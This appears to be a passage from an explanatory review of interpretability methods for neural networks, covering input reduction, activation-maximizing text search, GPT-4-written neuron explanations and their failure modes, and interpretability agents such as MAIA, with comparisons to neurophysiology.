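One paragraph describes how the inventor Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor. When asked what Tesla spent the money on, the network correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After reduction left only the word "did" of the question, the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

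The word "did" would be the critical feature by Tanaka's definition, because it is the simplest question that still produces the full response. A stricter threshold would not have prevented the reduction to "did", because the model's confidence rose.

The result was typical. With a slightly wider search for short versions, the questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 81 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones, on a 100-point scale of how closely an answer matches the correct one. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between a reduced question and one shortened at random to the same length, and people preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

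In another example, the paragraph says where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the network's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since training had never taught the network to be less confident when a question makes no sense. The network also still had the full paragraph, so it may have needed little of the question to pick the most likely answer.

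Reduction therefore finds an input that is sufficient for the response, but the network may not rely on that input in ordinary use. The same doubt applies to Tanaka's cells, because an ellipse with a projection, alone on a blank monitor, is also far from what a monkey normally sees. The shape looks like a sensible part of a water bottle, so it didn't arouse suspicion, whereas "did" is obviously absurd. But it could be just as unrepresentative of what normally drives the cell.

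In a task with three possible labels, a second network with a different design gave 150 reduced sentences the same label as the first network 81% of the time. Physiologists were reassured when a cell's neighbours also responded to its critical feature, but these two networks usually gave the same label to sentences that people found meaningless.

What remains of an image after most of it is removed can look meaningless to people and still correctly show what a network has learned. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks trained on small photographs still classified them confidently with 95% of each image masked, when people could no longer recognize anything. In a larger collection, pixels from the borders of the photographs were enough to train and test a network. The borders must therefore contain real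 clues to the category that nobody would have named.

Feng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The reduced questions then averaged 5.0 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't suffer. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened questions didn't produce the same improvement. Their method is a good way to make a network easier to interpret, but it doesn't explain the original network, which could answer from "did" alone. The paper cites no physiology.

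### Pruning a text, step by step

Zhou and Feng reduced inputs to a whole network. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, did it for individual units, in a small language model with 18,432 of them. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at each token. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the 20 passages from the training data that activate the unit most, each 1,024 tokens long, and set ten aside for testing.
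2. In each of the other ten, find the token where the activation peaks.
3. Show the model that token alone, then add the preceding tokens one by one until the activation reaches half its original value.
4. Blank out each token that remains. If the activation drops a lot, the token is important.
5. Replace each important token with likely alternatives suggested by a second language model, and keep the versions that retain at least half the activation.
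6. Combine the results in a graph that shows which tokens activate the unit and in which contexts. Use the graph to predict the activations in the ten passages set aside.

| | Tanaka's reduction | Foote and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The most effective of many objects | Ten of the 20 most effective passages |
| Direction | Removes details from the whole | Starts from one token and restores its context |
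| Response to be kept | About the maximum | Half the original activation |
| Who proposes variants | The experimenter | A language model |
| Result | A drawing and a description | A graph that predicts activations |

Starting from ten passages is a clear improvement, because the method can then keep more than one trigger for a unit that has several unrelated ones. The final test is also an improvement, because a drawing gives no prediction that could fail. The whole job took 48 hours on one graphics processor, or about nine seconds per unit.

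The threshold of one half is a weakness. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for the full passage, 2 for the last token alone, 6 for the last two, and 10 for the last three. Pruning stops at two tokens, because 6 is more than half of 10. The third token accounts for 4 of the 10 units of activation, but pruning removes it before the later steps can examine it. Step 5 can add to the loss, because a new version has to reach only half the activation of the pruned text and so can fall to a quarter of the original. The graph stores the activation for each path, so this second loss is at least visible.

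The test passages come from the same top 20, so they provide little evidence of how well the graph predicts weaker activations. Because the second language model suggests likely words, it will rarely produce a misspelling or an odd combination that would activate the unit more strongly. Foote and colleagues' review of related work covers research on language models and does not mention physiology.

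### Evolving a prompt

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for exactly such odd texts with a method they call evolutionary prompt optimization. A computer can brighten a pixel slightly, but it can't change "dog" slightly towards "example". It has to swap one token for another. Swaps chosen only to raise the activation soon produce gibberish, so the search maximizes

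*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *λ* · *H*(*t*)

where *f*(*t*) is the activation for text *t*, and *H*(*t*) is the cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a language model finds the text per token. Fluent text has a low *H*. The weight *λ* determines how much activation the search will give up for fluency.

Thompson and colleagues keep eight texts at once, each the best so far for a different *λ*, whereas researchers searching for images pick a single *λ* by taste. The texts are 12 tokens long and start out random. In every round, the computer uses the gradient to find 512 promising tokens for each position, then makes 32 copies of each text with one token replaced. It then selects the best of these 256 copies for each *λ*. Over 300 rounds, it tries 76,800 texts in about 200 seconds.

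The result is a series of texts that range from fluent to bizarre. For one unit in the language model Pythia-12B, a fairly natural text gave an activation of 2.6 and complete gibberish gave 6.7. Perplexity, which grows exponentially with *H*, was 82 for the first text and about 157,000 for the second, while ordinary text of this length is typically around 40. The series shows how much of the activation depends on text that nobody would write, but someone still has to decide which texts count as an explanation.

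Another unit responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search showed that it also responded to "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which the researchers did not find in their sample of real text. Many unrelated texts also activated the unit at levels below about 5, so looking only at the strongest texts would have made it seem more specialized than it is.

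Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches on this unit, each starting from a different random text and lasting 300 rounds. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. They acknowledge that the method often gets stuck in local optima. For example, if a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may make the text worse, so the search never reaches a better word that requires replacing both.

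Within each run, the computer also "restarts" every 30 rounds by discarding all but one of the eight texts. This helps the search explore, but the remaining text carries over what the run has already found, so this is not an independent start. The paper reports a single run for each of six other units. If one start in five came close to a unit's maximum, a single run would miss it 80% of the time, while ten independent runs would all miss it only 11% of the time. Ten runs would take about half an hour.

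Thompson and colleagues also used the search to try to maximize activity along 350 random directions in the model. Without a limit on fluency, the evolved texts produced more activity than the best examples among 100 million tokens of real text. When the evolved texts had to be reasonably fluent, the real examples produced slightly more. The paper by Thompson and colleagues cites no physiological studies.

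### Stopping when the explanation predicts

A researcher can also stop when an explanation predicts activations well enough. A team at OpenAI applied this test to all 307,200 neurons in one part of GPT-2 XL, an older language model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They gave GPT-4 a few excerpts that activated a neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and had it write a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the activation at every token of other excerpts. The team scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

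They also proposed a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes, compared with replacing them by the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average)

If the average changes the output by 0.10 and the predictions change it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation.

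According to OpenAI's own summary, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. At the time of the announcement, over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The average in the tenth layer was 0.147. The team then started from random combinations of neurons and adjusted them until GPT-4's explanations fitted better, which raised the average to 0.718. Physiologists cannot change a cell to suit an explanation in this way. The result shows that the layer contains combinations that are easier to explain than its neurons, but not that the model uses them.

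High scores are also partly luck. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) took neurons whose published explanations had all scored above 0.35 and repeated the procedure, giving GPT-4 the original instructions. The new scores averaged 0.23, probably in part because they used a weaker model to predict the activations. But they also point out that selecting neurons by their original score favours the original method, for the same reason that the top image in a physiologist's list scores lower when retested.

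### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in 1,000, there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in the five random excerpts, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed, even though half of what the explanation predicts is false.

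Huang and colleagues looked for such errors in 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They first had a language model write sentences that fit each neuron's explanation. The neurons responded to 64% of these sentences, so 36% were false positives. The researchers then collected text that activates the neurons and found that the explanations covered 50% of it, so the other half were false negatives. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

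These were supposed to be the best 0.6% of the explanations. Among them, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better on the new test. The new test is harsher than the old one because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that such explanations cover most of a neuron's strongest activations. Even so, someone who stopped at a score of 0.8 and used the explanation to predict when the neuron is active would often be wrong.

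Huang and colleagues then asked whether the neurons do what the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into the model while it reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect, so they changed many at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, while neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words had far more. The lack of effect from a single neuron is weak evidence against its explanation, since hundreds of neurons may contribute to the same answer. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence, because that problem affects both groups.

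Bills and colleagues had noticed that their explanations were often too broad. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI illustrated the problem with a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case that activates the unit, but also many that don't. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI therefore gave a language model the explanation and a mixture of texts, some from each tenth of the unit's activation range and some that do not activate it, and asked which texts activate the unit. This takes much less compute than predicting the activation on every token. Explanations written only from the texts that activated a unit most strongly were too narrow and did worse than explanations written from the whole range.

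The non-activating texts were random, so they rarely resembled what actually activates the unit. EleutherAI acknowledges that random texts are a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. In another test, a language model wrote new sentences to fit each explanation, and for many explanations it wrote sentences that did not activate the unit.

For some units, no list of inputs gives a good explanation. One unit in EleutherAI's study was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation. The researchers examined its effect on the model's output and found that it makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. They could have searched indefinitely for its preferred stimulus without discovering this.

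### Agents that decide when they have finished

Since 2024, researchers have also left the decision to stop to AI agents. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which studies units in vision networks. It can look up the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate new pictures from a description, and edit existing ones. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, it can put one on a dog and then on a child. It runs experiments and revises its hypothesis until it determines that it can answer the question it was given.

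The agent may stop at the first explanation that seems to fit. To reduce this risk, MAIA can use a new instance of its language model, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

Rott Shaham and colleagues' main test compares a unit's responses to pictures that fit the agent's description with its responses to neutral ones. MAIA did better than an older method that describes a fixed set of images that strongly activate the unit, and often about as well as human experts using the same tools. But a description can pass this test even if it is too broad. If a unit responds only to Venetian masks and the agent calls it a mask unit, pictures of assorted masks will still activate it more than pictures of red buses. The researchers also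 built artificial units whose triggers they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these units to the older method's, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

Later agents have stricter rules, or at least more explicit ones.

- The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) experiments until its explanation is stable, then scores it on new images. If the explanation fails, the agent starts testing again.
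- *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests explanations on pairs of matched texts and can keep several for a unit that responds to unrelated things. A few rounds of revision were enough to improve on standard explanations.
- In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent writes down in advance which result would refute its hypothesis, then intervenes on the component. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, it moves on to the next component.
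- *AnyBottle* (2026) tells a version of MAIA to stop "when confident" and makes it conclude after 25 rounds if it hasn't.

Writing down beforehand which result would refute a hypothesis is an improvement, because the agent can't reinterpret a failure afterwards. But stopping at the first success is risky if the agent can keep proposing hypotheses. Suppose each wrong hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing a test and the agent tries up to five of them. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An agent that can revise its explanation until the score is high enough runs the same risk. The remedy is again a final test on fresh data.

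None of these rules requires a second, independent run to reach the same explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on components of language models that earlier researchers had explained. The agent stops when it declares a final hypothesis, after 4.5 rounds on average. They ran it three times on every component, but they averaged the accuracy of the runs and did not use agreement between them to decide when to stop. The agent did about as well as a single request to the same language model with a fixed set of results, so choosing its own experiments brought no consistent benefit. That may be different for newer models.

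Agreement with the published explanations was also an unreliable standard. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

They also found signs that the language model behind the agent had memorized at least one of the published studies. This limits what repeated runs can show. Yamane and colleagues started each lineage from different random shapes, so a false lead in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Three runs of an agent all start from the same language model, with the same memorized material and the same built-in assumptions about what a component is likely to do. They can therefore all produce the same explanation even if none of their experiments supports it. A run with a different language model would be a better check,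 though two models trained on the same papers could still make the same mistake.
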